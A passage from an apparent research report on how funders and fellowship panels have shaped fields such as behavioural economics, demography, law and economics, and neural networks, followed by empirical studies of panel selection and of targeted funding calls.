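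Experimental economists drifted away too. They insisted on paying their subjects and never deceiving them, while Kahneman and Tversky had come to rely on questionnaires about hypothetical choices. Their joint working group met for the last time in February 1988.

Wanner became president of Russell Sage, which joined the programme in 1986 and carried on alone after Sloan withdrew in 1989. Wanner had therefore shaped the programmes of both the field's funders. In 1992 Russell Sage's trustees cut the annual budget and redirected the programme towards social policy, leaving the choice of policy problems to a "Roundtable" of behavioural economists. Its members award small grants to younger scholars and, since 1994, have taught a two-week summer workshop for about 30 graduate students and junior faculty. Svorenčík and Truc describe the Roundtable as both promoter and gatekeeper. The people Wanner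 had backed were now choosing and teaching their successors, as the supervisors do in O'Connor's model.

The field broadened anyway, splitting from the mid-2000s into increasingly independent specialties, some of which drew on neuroscience, genetics or anthropology. In the 1980s American economists without European co-authors wrote about 75% of its articles, but by the end of the 2010s their share was 30%. Universities in Zurich, Amsterdam, Bonn and elsewhere had set up their own centres, and the Roundtable mattered less once students had other ways to enter the field.

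### Demography and the Population Council

American demography, the study of births, deaths and migration, had two main patrons in the 1930s. The Milbank Memorial Fund, a public health charity, hoped that birth control would reduce poverty, and its programme also had eugenic aims. The fund helped to establish the field's professional association, first journal and first graduate programme, at Princeton. The federal government wanted forecasts for economic planning. *American Demographers and Global Population Policy in the Postwar World* (Merchant, 2021) reports that the Milbank researchers studied why people had children and how to influence them, while the government's demographers collected data and predicted growth.

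The balance changed in 1944, when the Rockefeller Foundation became the largest patron of the Princeton office. The office's director, Frank Notestein, and his colleague Kingsley Davis had argued that colonial rule and foreign companies were keeping poor countries from industrialising. They expected birth rates to fall once those countries developed, and they recommended decolonisation and aid. Social scientists at the foundation were sceptical. By 1948 Notestein had dropped imperialism from his explanation and described population growth as the obstacle to development. Merchant thinks he was probably responding to the foundation. Both men still believed that development would slow population growth, but they had realised that American philanthropists would not fund development. This is a case of a funder steering a field's leaders, and it can be dated from letters and publications.

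In 1952 Notestein and John D. Rockefeller 3rd, a grandson of the oil magnate, set up the Population Council to promote birth control abroad. In its first five years, it gave fellowships to 69 students from 21 countries. The Council expected them to take degrees in demography, return home and persuade their governments to offer family planning. It chose fellows for their fit with this programme, including where they would work afterwards.

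One of them was Mercedes Concepcion, a Filipina biostatistician whom the Council's demographic director invited to study in the United States. She asked to go to Princeton, but its programme did not yet admit women, so she went to Chicago. In 1964 the Ford Foundation founded a Population Institute at the University of the Philippines and made her its director. Four years later President Marcos put her in charge of a population committee, which recommended family planning, and this became law in 1971. A panel looking only for talent might well have picked Concepcion too, but it would not have given her an existing diagnosis of her country's problems.

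The Council and Ford also decided much of what demographers worked on. By 1970 they had completed about 400 surveys of women's knowledge of, attitudes toward and use of contraception in at least 50 countries. The surveys advertised the coil, a new contraceptive, and produced figures that the Council could show to governments as evidence of demand. Critics objected to vague questions and badly trained interviewers. Still, the work gave demographers ways to estimate birth and death rates from a few survey answers in countries without reliable records.

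An influential 1958 study shows how a patron could define the research question. The president of the World Bank wanted a pamphlet explaining that rapid population growth held back development. Notestein replied that he had no evidence, so the Bank paid the Princeton office to look for some. The demographer Ansley Coale and the economist Edgar Hoover simulated India's economy and found that after 30 years income per person would be 40% higher if birth rates fell by half. But they had assumed that families with fewer children would save more and that extra people would add too little to national income to offset their numbers. Advocates nonetheless cited the result as proof that population growth blocked development.

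Demographers who disagreed had few American patrons, because Rockefeller, Ford, the Council and, from 1965, the US government all wanted lower birth rates abroad. Government spending to lower them rose from $10 million in 1965 to nearly $125 million in 1972. Dissent survived mainly where American money had less influence. French-speaking countries sent fewer students to the United States, and their demographers usually trained in France, where scholars took a different view of population growth. In the late 1960s, Latin American economists and demographers systematically attacked Coale and Hoover's thesis.

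Susan Greenhalgh and other historians had already suggested that demographers adapted their theories to suit population control. Merchant goes further, arguing that the funders' worries came first and that demography never gave those worries more than ambivalent support. The Council's fellowships long kept a similar rule. A later notice in Times Higher Education restricts them to proposals about the developing world. Education Observer's *Population Council Fellowships in the Social Sciences* lists 20 awards, with preference for applicants from developing countries who are committed to returning home.

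### Law and economics

Law and economics examines legal rules by asking what incentives they create. It began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s, partly with money from the Volker Fund, a charity sympathetic to free markets. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) summarises the field's history as told in a 2008 book on the conservative legal movement by the political scientist Steven Teles. Much of the early success came from one organiser, Henry Manne, who ran economics seminars for law professors and judges. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one. Manne also set up fellowships that let economists take law degrees, and 16 of the 33 fellows went on to academic posts, mostly in law schools.

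The John M. Olin Foundation, whose founder believed that markets guaranteed both efficiency and fairness, gave Manne's centre in Miami $100,000 in 1974. By the time the foundation closed in 2005, it had spent more than $68 million on law and economics, according to *Linking Law and Economics*, published by Philanthropy Roundtable, an American association of donors. From the 1980s, most of the money went to elite law schools, on the theory that less prominent schools would feel obliged to follow.

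Olin therefore chose the approach and the universities but let the universities choose the people. In a seminar on Teles's book at the group blog Crooked Timber (2009), Henry Farrell notes that the recipients included law schools that were not conservative, such as Berkeley's, whereas Manne built an openly libertarian law school at George Mason University. Professors at the elite schools could admit students who had no interest in Olin's politics, and many of the field's scholars lean left.

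Student awards still favour law and economics. Stanford Law School's *Availability of Research Grants and Fellowship Support* (2026) lists funding of up to $8,000 to promote studies in the subject. Olin's gifts still pay for part of it, more than 20 years after the foundation closed. In *Law School Gets $10 Million Gift*, a student newspaper article, Harvard's Steven Shavell said that many student fellows had gone on to teach law, and that this success probably influenced the size of Olin's grant. A law school that wanted another grant therefore had reason to favour students who seemed likely to become professors.

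A separate John M. Olin Fellowship, discussed in Cady (2010), supported aspiring law professors. The Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers, later ran a successor, so the successor's applicants presumably came mostly from people the network already reached.

At first this almost certainly widened legal scholarship. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, recalled getting tenure for pointing out to bankruptcy scholars that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. Law also had plenty of other funding. The Ford Foundation had supported liberal legal organisations and programmes at leading law schools, including fellowships, since the 1950s.

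By the 1980s the newcomers had become part of the establishment, and an important challenge to them came from behavioural economics, which had a different patron. In 1998 Thaler, Christine Jolls and Cass Sunstein published a behavioural approach to law and economics in the *Stanford Law Review*, dropping the assumption that people behave rationally. Richard Posner, who had done much to build the older approach, argued against them in the same issue. Wanner's grants were meant to change economics, and they ended up widening the debate in law and economics, a field that Olin had built.

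### Neural networks in Canada

Geoffrey Hinton moved to Toronto in 1987, partly because the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a largely taxpayer-funded body, offered him a fellowship. In 2004 he, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others proposed a new programme, which CIFAR agreed to fund as Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. CIFAR's *Geoffrey Hinton* lists him as the programme's director from 2004 to 2013.

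Most AI researchers then considered neural networks a dead end. *Meet the Man Google Hired to Make AI a Reality* (2014), a profile of Hinton, describes a small budget and an invitation-only group of computer scientists, biologists, electrical engineers, neuroscientists, physicists and psychologists. About 15 people came to an early gathering in Vancouver. CIFAR had chosen Hinton as director, and he chose members who already wanted to work on how brains and machines learn.

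The programme of the group's 2007 summer school shows what entered the agenda. In the University of Toronto's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2007), Hinton and Bengio taught networks with many layers. Other tutorials covered human vision, including what happens when each eye sees a different image. Researchers who preferred hand-written rules, or learning methods unrelated to the brain, had little reason to attend, and little need to, because the rest of AI was open to them.

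CIFAR's programme was narrow on its own, but within AI as a whole it kept alive an approach that few others wanted, much as stubborn researchers do in Zollman's model. Related work had at least one other home, the computational neuroscience unit that Hinton set up at University College London between 1998 and 2001. Most of the researchers invited to CIFAR's group also had university posts, so CIFAR needed to pay for little more than time and meetings.

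It is hard to say how much would have been lost without CIFAR's support. CIFAR (2024) credits that support with helping to change expert opinion, and in 2018 Hinton, Bengio and another member, Yann LeCun, shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. But faster computers and larger datasets were coming anyway, and all three were committed to neural networks before 2004. The account of a lonely struggle also comes largely from Hinton and LeCun, whose approach succeeded.

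### Histories of winners

Historians write about these fields because the fields succeeded, which limits what their histories can prove. Suppose 100 funders each try to start a field, 20 succeed, and 16 of those 20 paid for fellowships. If 64 of the 80 that failed also paid for fellowships, the fellowships made no difference, because one attempt in five succeeded with or without them. If only 32 of the 80 did, a third of the attempts with fellowships succeeded, compared with about 8% of the rest. A historian who studies only the successes can't tell these two cases apart.

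For his broader 2017 survey, Muehlhauser read or skimmed more than 50 book-length histories. He worked for Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted lessons for research on the risks of advanced AI. He mainly concluded that funders have tried most of the obvious ways to build a field, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and centres, and that these often work. But he drew some of his cases from collections of philanthropic success stories, and favoured those that resembled the AI field of 2016. His "often" is therefore a judgement about fields that mostly did well, and funders can't use it to estimate their odds of success.

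The survey is mainly about growth, but its most thorough case, bioethics, also bears on breadth. Charities and other funders had spent perhaps $10–20 million on the field by the end of the 1970s. Many of the early bioethicists were theologians or philosophers, who tended to be more cautious about new medical techniques than doctors were. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984 about 84% did. The one textbook available to the new teachers was *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, written by early recruits to an institute that the Kennedy Foundation had funded. A few hires at one institute thus had a large influence on how generations of doctors learned to discuss ethics. Muehlhauser thinks that bioethicists are probably more diverse today.

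Muehlhauser also looked at two fields that stayed small. Cryonics preserves people at low temperatures in the hope that future doctors can revive them, and molecular nanotechnology aims to build objects atom by atom with tiny machines. Philanthropists kept both going. In each, advocates courted the public before doing much technical work and disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields, who then shut them out. The Sloan group did roughly the opposite with economists. Muehlhauser is very unsure whether these tactics mattered, because the ideas may not work, and two failures are too few to settle the question.

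Failures inside a successful field are more useful, because the subject stays the same. Manne tried to build up law and economics at several universities, and a literature review from the Urban Institute, an American research organisation, compares the results. At Rochester the administration and a sympathetic faculty supported him, but he could not attract enough philanthropic money. At Emory he had Olin's backing and failed anyway. He succeeded at George Mason. So money seems to have been necessary for Manne, but not enough. The comparison is loose, since he had more experience by the time he reached George Mason.

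The Philanthropy Roundtable's history says only that Manne's centre "migrated" from Miami to Emory and then to George Mason, without mentioning that one of the stops was a failure. The Roundtable's *Olin Brings Law and Economics to Campus* also calls it highly doubtful that the scholarship would have taken root as it did without Olin, though the field had begun at Chicago decades before Olin's first grant. The Population Council publishes the impressive posts that its former fellows hold, but this gives no information about fellows who left research. Critics also have a reason to make funders look powerful, because their arguments depend on it.

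Histories that funders pay for aren't always flattering. According to the Sloan Foundation's *National Academy of Sciences*, Sloan gave $600,000 in 2020 for a National Academies study of behavioural economics, which was meant to "celebrate the work of seminal researchers" and raise unaddressed challenges. Svorenčík and Truc wrote their account of gatekeeping and neglected rivals for the committee in charge of that study. Muehlhauser's survey and the Urban Institute's review both discuss failures, and both had support from Open Philanthropy, according to Coefficient Giving's *History of Philanthropy*.

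A better design would follow many fields from the start, whatever became of them. A project at Linköping University in Sweden comes closer to this than any single history. It traces 22 areas of the life sciences in Germany, Britain and the United States from 1750 into the twentieth century, using records of scientists' funding, research and social networks. Scientists and officials judged an area's promise by its success in the academic job market, so money and prestige went to areas where competition was already fiercest. The researchers conclude that academic science is good at developing ideas close to what it already does well, but may overlook more distant or unusual ones. Much of the period came before modern fellowships, so this is evidence about the conditions in which funders work. It makes a patron like CIFAR, which backed an approach that was out of favour in the job market, look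 more valuable.

### What survives the objection

The histories can't show that fellowships build fields, or that any selection rule makes success more likely. Claims about changes within a field are better supported when letters, grants and publications date the changes. Notestein changed his explanation of poverty within four years of gaining a new patron, and Simon's approach lost its place in Sloan's programme within about a year. Both would still count as changes in the agenda even if demography and behavioural economics had later collapsed.

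In all four fields, funders made their most important choice before anyone advertised a fellowship, when they picked a leader, a small group or a set of universities. This pattern may be partly an illusion, because historians like stories with founders. But grant records confirm that Wanner, before he had a programme, paid for Thaler's year in Vancouver, and that Olin was supporting Manne before it turned to the elite law schools. Sloan's choice of Donald Norman had mattered in the same way for cognitive science.

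Having rival funders also seems to limit narrowing. The evidence comes from comparing places or periods within a field where researchers had more or fewer patrons to choose from. Francophone demographers kept their distance from the American consensus, and behavioural economics broadened as European universities took it up. Counting funders is not enough, though, because American demographers had several rich patrons with the same aim, and behavioural economics had two foundations that relied on the same officer.

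Even this pattern is probably less reassuring than it looks. Successful fields attract new funders, who can reverse an early narrowing of the agenda, so historians mostly see the cases that recovered. If a funder picked the wrong approach and nobody else stepped in, the field would probably have died out with its agenda still narrow, and few people would have written its history.

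## What selection panels reward when they choose fellows

Histories record whom a funder backed. Application files also cover the people it turned down, so they are better evidence of what a panel rewards. Funders seldom open these files to outsiders, though, and reviewers often can't put their own criteria into words. The Sloan Foundation, the early patron of cognitive science and behavioural economics, is an exception. Ayoubi, Barbosu and colleagues (2020), in *What matters in funding*, analysed 2,494 applications for its research fellowships from 2015 to 2019. (Barbosu worked for the foundation.)

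### Continuity and popular topics in the Sloan fellowships

The fellowships give about $70,000 over two years to assistant professors in the United States and Canada, usually within six years of their doctorate. The foundation says it looks for accomplishment, creativity and the potential to lead, so its stated criteria concern the person. But applicants also submit a two-year research plan, which a committee of distinguished scientists in their field reads. In the five fields that Ayoubi and colleagues studied, 399 applications, or 16%, succeeded.

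Ayoubi and colleagues compared texts using a program that turns each document into a list of numbers, with similar lists for documents with related vocabulary. Similarity scores can range from −1 to 1. Two abstracts about the same Mars mission scored 0.86, while one of them scored 0.22 against an abstract about isolating the element americium. The researchers used a threshold of 0.85 for two tests. They called a plan continuous with the applicant's past work if it scored above the threshold against at least one of the applicant's earlier abstracts. They called it close to a topic of general interest if it did so against at least one article published since 2000 in *Nature* or *Science*, the two leading general science journals. About two-thirds of the plans passed each test.

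In the life sciences and chemistry, where about 18% of applications succeeded, continuity added 6.6 percentage points to an applicant's chance of winning, and closeness to a topic in *Nature* or *Science* added 10, after adjusting for age, gender, university, publications and citations. These figures apply to plans whose closest match had just appeared. The continuity bonus shrank by 1.7 points for every year since the matching paper, and the topic bonus by 0.7. For a typical plan that met both criteria, with matches about two and a half and seven years old respectively, the estimates imply bonuses of roughly 2 and 5 points.

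The finding about topics is also more robust than the one about continuity. When Ayoubi and colleagues used the similarity scores instead of a cutoff, plans closer to *Nature* and *Science* still did better, but continuity helped only above a score of about 0.75. Panels also marked down applicants whose past papers were all alike. They seem to have liked people with some range who planned to continue recent work, a milder preference than one for specialists. Working at one of the top 20 universities added 12 points, more than either feature of the plan.

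In physics, publications and citations made a clear difference, but continuity and topic did not. Physicists often work in large teams that choose their topics collectively, so a committee may learn little about a person from the topic. The method may also have missed a real effect, because four in five physics plans passed each test, which left few others to compare them with. The estimated bonus for topic was 2.4 points, with a margin of error of nearly 9 points either way, so the true bonus could be as large as the one in the life sciences.

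Nobody assigned topics to applicants at random, so the bonus may not be for the topic itself. People who choose popular subjects may be stronger in ways that a committee can see but publication counts don't measure. A committee might also judge, perhaps correctly, that a subject is popular because it is promising. The files end with the decision, so they don't show whether winners later change topic.

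Even so, they provide a real ratio to compare with the invented 1.5 in the model of a growing field. Among the Sloan winners, 71% had plans close to *Nature* or *Science*, compared with 61% of the unsuccessful applicants. So about 18% of such plans succeeded, compared with about 12% of the others, a ratio of roughly 1.5 before adjusting for other differences between the applicants.

The consequences differ from those in the model because *Nature* and *Science* cover thousands of subjects. A panel with this preference excludes some of the most unusual work in a discipline but doesn't push everyone towards one approach. The fellowships are also too few, at about 80 a year across five large fields, to change any of those fields much.

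### Novel proposals and expert reviewers

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) report an experiment on reviewers, which Avin later used to set how far his simulated reviewers could see. They worked with an American medical school that had invited ideas for research on hormone-related diseases and received 150 short proposals, each by one person. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them.

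Reviewers whose own papers were furthest from a proposal's subject scored it about one point higher than those whose papers were closest. Reviewers were assigned at random, so the difference must come from them. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more flaws. Rivalry is an unlikely explanation, because the gap was about the same for senior and junior reviewers and did not widen sharply for the closest proposals.

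Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by checking how many pairs of a proposal's standard medical keywords had never appeared together in the published literature. Scores rose with a little novelty, then fell for the most novel fifth of proposals. Reviewers disagreed no more about these proposals than about others, as they might have if some had seen a promising risk and others a mistake. The evidence here is weaker than for the result about expertise, because novelty can't be randomly assigned. They controlled for the subject, the author's publications and the proposal's length, but the most novel ideas may still have been worse.

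On the Sloan committees, by contrast, a life sciences or chemistry plan that closely resembled a committee member's own papers had a 6.4-point better chance of winning. Boudreau and colleagues' reviewers worked alone and didn't know whose proposal they were reading, whereas Sloan's committees choose between named people. In an earlier study, Li found that the US National Institutes of Health was more likely to fund proposals that cited members of the reviewing committee, but also that committees judged such proposals more accurately. A reviewer can therefore favour familiar work and still be the best judge of it, so a funder that removes specialists to avoid favouritism may also lose their judgement.

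### What panels predict

Several funders have let researchers check whether their panels picked people who went on to do well. The European Molecular Biology Organization supports postdoctoral researchers and young group leaders. An expert interviews each applicant, committee members score them separately, and the committee then meets to decide. Bornmann, Wallon and Ledin (2008), in *Does the Committee Peer Review Select the Best Applicants for Funding?*, followed 668 of its postdoctoral applicants from 1998. The 130 winners later published 31% more papers than the rejected applicants, and other researchers cited those papers 22% more. These figures combine the effects of good selection with those of the fellowship's money and a good laboratory.

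Winners and losers also overlap a great deal, which the averages don't show. Bornmann, Wallon and Ledin measured later success by the h-index, the largest number h such that a person has h papers with at least h citations each. They counted a winner as a mistake if the winner's later h-index was no higher than the median loser's, and a loser as a mistake if the loser's was at least as high as the median winner's. If a panel chose at random, about half of each group would count as mistakes, or slightly more because ties count too.

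| | Winners who did no better than the middle loser | Losers who did at least as well as the middle winner |
|---|---|---|
| EMBO postdoctoral fellows, 1998 | 37% | 48% |
| EMBO young group leaders, 2001–02 | 26% | 32% |
| Random choice | 50% or more | 50% or more |

EMBO's committee did clearly better than chance when choosing group leaders, who had longer records to judge, but only somewhat better when choosing postdoctoral fellows. Nearly half the postdoctoral applicants it rejected matched or beat its typical fellow. With one place for every five applicants, the committee could hardly have avoided most of its rejections, and EMBO's entry rules had already screened out weak candidates.

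Bornmann, Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar (2009), in *A Meta-evaluation of Scientific Research Proposals*, compared the winners among applicants to a Dutch social science council with an equal number of rejected applicants, those with the most-cited earlier papers. In psychology, the winners' average h-index over the next three years was 3.1, compared with 3.5 for this group and 2.4 for all rejected applicants. Most differences after the decision were small enough to be due to chance. The council had removed the weakest applicants but couldn't rank the good ones, and EMBO's committee had similar difficulty when judged by citations.

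When a panel can't tell good applicants apart, other preferences can decide who is chosen. Bornmann and Daniel (2005), in *Selection of research fellowship recipients by committee peer review*, found signs of this at the Boehringer Ingelheim Fonds, a German foundation for basic biomedical research. Its seven trustees turned down about 65% of the applicants whom external reviewers had recommended. Among applicants for doctoral fellowships, subject, gender and host institution affected the trustees' decisions, even after Bornmann and Daniel allowed for grades and for the ratings of reviewers and staff. Selecting fellows by subject shapes the research agenda, though here it may partly reflect the foundation's biomedical mission. Bornmann and Daniel found no such influence on postdoctoral awards, but that analysis covered only 134 people and could easily have missed one.

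The fellows' papers drew far more citations than the average paper in their fields. That comparison leaves out the rejected applicants, so it is weak evidence that the trustees chose well among the applicants.

### How far reviewers agree

The trustees settled 76% of cases in the first of up to three rounds of discussion, which Bornmann and Daniel take as a sign of agreement. But the trustees approved only about a quarter of applicants, so at least two-thirds of those early decisions must have been rejections, which are much easier to agree on than the choice of the best remaining applicants.

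Reviewers who score applications separately agree only modestly. Reinhart (2009), in *Peer review of grant applications in biology and medicine*, studied 496 applications to the Swiss National Science Foundation and found a reliability of 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no agreement beyond chance. Reliability was 0.45 in biology but only 0.20 in medicine, although the funder and year were the same. In the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, differences between proposals explained 26% of the variation in scores, and differences between reviewers explained 19%.

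*Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* examined 227 applications reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences. Applications with better average scores led to more citations, but the amount of disagreement among reviewers made no difference. These results don't support choosing proposals that split the panel as a way to find risky ideas with a large payoff.

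All 227 had won funding, which limits what they can show. Lindner and Nakamura (2015) explain why in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*. At the National Institutes of Health, winners' scores cover a narrow range, and officials pick the few winners with poorer scores for particular reasons. The agency also gets applicants to fix the faults that reviewers found, so the funded project differs slightly from the one they scored. Data on winners alone cannot show whether panels reject good ideas that their members disagree about.

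### Ties to the panel

The best-known study of a fellowship panel, *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997), is about favouritism. In 1995 the Swedish Medical Research Council gave postdoctoral fellowships to 16 of the 62 men and 4 of the 52 women who applied. Wennerås and Wold, who had to go to court to get the reviewers' scores, found that a woman needed the equivalent of about three more papers in *Nature* or *Science* to receive the same competence score as a man.

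A tie to someone on the committee raised an applicant's score slightly more than being a man did. The council made reviewers step aside when they had ties to an applicant, but the remaining members still scored these applicants higher than others with similar publications. Some of these applicants may have had better training than their publications showed.

Studies have not consistently found a bias against women. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* describes a large body of conflicting evidence, including an analysis of 21 earlier studies in which men were 7% more likely to win grants and a review that mostly found fair treatment. In Sweden, a 2008 replication using newer medical applications found that women's scores were 10% higher than men's. Applicants with a tie to a reviewer still received a bonus of about 15%, so of the two 1997 findings, only favouritism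 towards connected applicants was replicated.

Wennerås and Wold found that an applicant's field of research made no difference to the competence score. The council's procedure also limited competition between fields, because each of its 11 committees covered one area of research and usually chose between one and three fellows. If every committee stays within that range, 20 places can't produce an effective number of areas below 8.7 out of 11, whatever the reviewers prefer.

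Within each area, however, a reviewer who disliked a proposal's topic could ruin even the strongest candidate's chances. Reviewers gave up to 4 points each for competence, method and the relevance of the proposal, and the council multiplied the three scores. An applicant with full marks for competence and method but only 1 for relevance scored 16, almost the same as a middling applicant with 2.5 on all three.

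### How early awards compound

A small preference matters more if each award makes the next one more likely. The sociologist Robert Merton called this the Matthew effect in 1968, after the Gospel verse in which those who have much receive more. Six funders in Canada, Austria, Luxembourg and Britain have pooled the records of 109,624 applications to 14 programmes, so researchers can see how the advantage arises.

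Among applicants for an early-career award, 26% of winners later won another award from the same funder, compared with 15% of those who lost. Most of this gap reflects differences between the applicants. Among those just above and just below the funding line, who were much alike, the figures were 20% and 18%. An early award therefore seems to raise the chance of a later one by 2 or 3 percentage points, though this estimate is somewhat uncertain.

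Winners' advantage comes mainly from applying again more often. Among applicants of the same estimated quality, 36% of winners and 29% of losers had applied again within five years. Winners' later applications did not score higher, so the earlier award does not seem to have impressed reviewers.

Wang and colleagues (2019) found that people who narrowly missed an early award and applied again later produced more influential work than narrow winners. The pooled records contain the same pattern, but it largely disappears when the comparison includes everyone who applied the first time. The difference more likely reflects who reapplies than any benefit from rejection. Losers tend to reapply only if their work is already well cited, while winners reapply either way. Those who give up after a narrow rejection would then include many who were as good as winners who carried on.

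Each funder tracked only its own applications, so the records don't show where the missing applicants went. Some losers may have found funding elsewhere or moved abroad. In Luxembourg, where the national fund encourages follow-up applications, 46% of narrow winners later won funding again, compared with 14% of narrow losers who later won. At Canada's health research agency, 50% of narrow losers later won funding, compared with 38% of narrow winners, though the difference may be due to chance. The agency's bridging grants for highly ranked applicants who miss out may be one reason the losers did better.

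How returning applicants affect the research agenda depends on what rejected people can do next. If a panel accepts 30 of 100 applicants from approach A and 20 of 100 from approach B, and 36% of winners and 29% of losers apply again, about 31 people return from A and 30 from B, so A makes up 51% of the returning group. If the field has one funder and only 5% of losers return, with the same 36% of winners, about 14 people return from A and 11 from B, and A makes up 56%. The panel is equally biased in both cases, but A's share is higher in the second because rejected people have no other funder to apply to and few of them return.

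### Fields without a settled mainstream

Nearly all this evidence comes from biology, medicine, chemistry and physics, which have leading journals, long publication records and thousands of potential reviewers. A very new field has few of these, so some findings apply to it better than others.

The preference for popular topics probably carries over to a new field in a different form. A new field has no twenty-year archive of prominent articles for a plan to resemble, so reviewers must judge which questions are important in some other way. Reviewers from a neighbouring discipline will find most of the field's proposals highly novel, and the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues suggests that they will give those proposals lower scores. For reviewers from inside the field, the nearest thing to a mainstream is their own work. Sloan's committees favoured plans that resembled their members' papers,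 and this preference matters more when a panel of six makes up a tenth of the field.

Rewarding continuity would do more harm in a young field, because many applicants have to change subject to enter it. A panel that wanted continuity might well have kept the physicist Max Delbrück out of biology. Reviewers also have less evidence for judging newcomers. Sloan's applicants had published 28 papers on average, while a funder choosing students or recent graduates may see none. EMBO's committee made more mistakes with less experienced applicants, and panels may rely more on the name of a university or a familiar referee when applicants have short records.

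The finding about personal ties is the most worrying for a small field. About 12% of the Swedish applicants, who came from medical research across the whole country, had a connection to a committee member. In a field of 60 people, most applicants will have studied or worked with somebody on the panel, or with one of that person's colleagues. Asking connected reviewers to step aside did not remove the bonus for connected applicants in Sweden, and in a small field it might leave nobody to review the applications.

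Low agreement between reviewers is less of a threat to breadth. A panel whose members disagree at random behaves partly like a lottery, which is unfair to good applicants but doesn't favour any topic. A panel narrows a field only if its members share a preference, which they can do even when their scores differ widely. (The discussion of alignment fellowships covers how well judges of AI safety proposals agree.) A young field is also likely to have only one panel, whereas the Swedish council had 11, so its funder would need to write a rule to ensure that places are spread across topics.

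Tests of whether panels choose well rely on citations within a few years, so they could easily miss the value of work that is slow to gain recognition, such as Geoffrey Hinton's on neural networks.

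## Whether awards and funding calls change what researchers study

A fellow who wins an award for work on quantum computing and spends the next decade on it may have planned to do so anyway. To find out whether awards change what people study, researchers compare the later work of winners, rejected applicants, and similar scientists who never applied. If only the winners move towards the funder's topic, the award probably caused the change. If rejected applicants move just as far while non-applicants don't, the call for proposals is a more likely cause than the money.

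### Twenty-one Swedish calls

In *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, Mancuso and Broström (2023) made all three comparisons using records from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research. Between 2011 and 2018, this independent foundation issued 21 calls on subjects it wanted to strengthen, such as cybersecurity, infection biology and materials for energy. It received 1,234 applications and funded 152, about 12%. These were project grants, not fellowships, so the study is evidence about selection for programme fit in general.

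For each call, Mancuso and Broström also listed the scientists in Sweden who could plausibly have applied, meaning those who were then publishing in the same subject areas as the serious applicants. They used a text-analysis program to score how closely each person's papers resembled the text of the call in each year from five years before the call to five years after.

Before the call, applicants tended to be more senior than other researchers and already closer to its subject. So Mancuso and Broström matched them with non-applicants who had similar careers and publication records, and whose work had been about equally close to the call in each of the previous five years. They then compared how much each group changed, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the applicants' average score rises from 0.70 to 0.85 while their matches' score rises from 0.70 to 0.73. The estimated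 effect is 0.15 minus 0.03, or 0.12. The subtraction removes any trend towards the subject that both groups shared. The method assumes that the two groups were on parallel paths, and their scores from before the call gave no sign that they weren't.

The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the scores vary between scientists:

| Group | Compared with | Extra movement towards the call |
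|---|---|---|
| All applicants | Matched non-applicants | 0.12 |
| Rejected applicants | Matched non-applicants | 0.12 |
| Winners | Matched rejected applicants | −0.02, indistinguishable from zero |

A shift of 0.12 is modest, taking a scientist from the middle of a bell-shaped distribution to about the 55th percentile. The margin of error on the last row is about 0.06 either way, so winning probably moved scientists by less than half the gap between applicants and non-applicants.

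Mancuso and Broström checked two ways they might have missed a real effect of the money. Winners might have published more papers of every kind, which would hide the relevant ones in the average, but their output did not grow significantly faster than the losers'. The effect might also have come late, but applicants stopped moving closer to the call after about the third year. Junior men who won even seemed to move away from the call compared with men who lost, though this result comes from splitting a small group of winners several ways and may not hold up elsewhere.

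Mancuso and Broström suggest that the effect came from writing the proposal. Applicants read up on the subject, thought of projects and found collaborators, and they kept the ideas and contacts even if they didn't win a grant. Many of those who didn't presumably found money elsewhere. Since the foundation didn't hold winners tightly to their plans, its grants worked rather like prizes for people who were already well placed. In an earlier study of a Swiss programme for interdisciplinary work, Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2019) similarly found that applicants published more and drew on a broader range of knowledge afterwards, whether or not they won.

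Another possible explanation is that people apply to a call because they are already turning towards its subject. Matching on past papers can't detect a plan that has not yet produced one. In the published version of *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, Mancuso and Broström (2026) say that they have not definitively separated the effect of the treatment from that of selection. The finding that winning made little difference is therefore more secure than the finding that the call did. Either way, a funder that compared only its winners with non-applicants would have credited its money with a change that happened without it.

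The result could be quite different in a young field, for two reasons. First, applicants in Sweden made up less than 1% of the scientists who could have applied, so a shift of 0.12 among them moved the whole group by about 0.001. If 40 of a field's 60 members applied to its only funder and shifted by the same amount, the field would move by 0.08. Second, Sweden has other funders. In a field with only one, the money would matter much more because it would determine who stayed in the field.

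### Targeted grants in Norway and Switzerland

In Norway and Switzerland, project leaders changed their research focus gradually, and about as much under open funding as under targeted funding. *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, a summary from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), describes this comparison of grants for topics the funder chose with grants for topics the researchers proposed.

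Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant had more distinctive topics, but the same researchers' publications as a whole shifted much less. A scientist can evidently do what the funder asked for as a side project while the rest of the laboratory continues its work, which is a milder version of the window dressing that Gläser and Laudel describe. An evaluator who reads only the papers that acknowledge the grant will therefore overestimate how much the funder changed the research. The study covers only publications, so it would miss changes in, for example, work with companies or public agencies.

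### The price of a change of topic

Larger sums might still change what scientists study. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much money this takes, using applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH accepts proposals on almost any health-related subject, but it also sets money aside for targeted calls, which it used to try to widen the agenda. NIH staff told Myers that they use these calls to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio, and one institute's director listed opening up neglected fields as one of their purposes.

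Myers scored how similar each scientist's earlier papers were to each call, giving more weight to shared terms that are rare. He then modelled the chance that a scientist applies:

$$\Pr(\text{apply}) = \alpha + \sigma \cdot \text{similarity} + \phi \cdot \text{money} + \delta \cdot \text{expected rivals}$$

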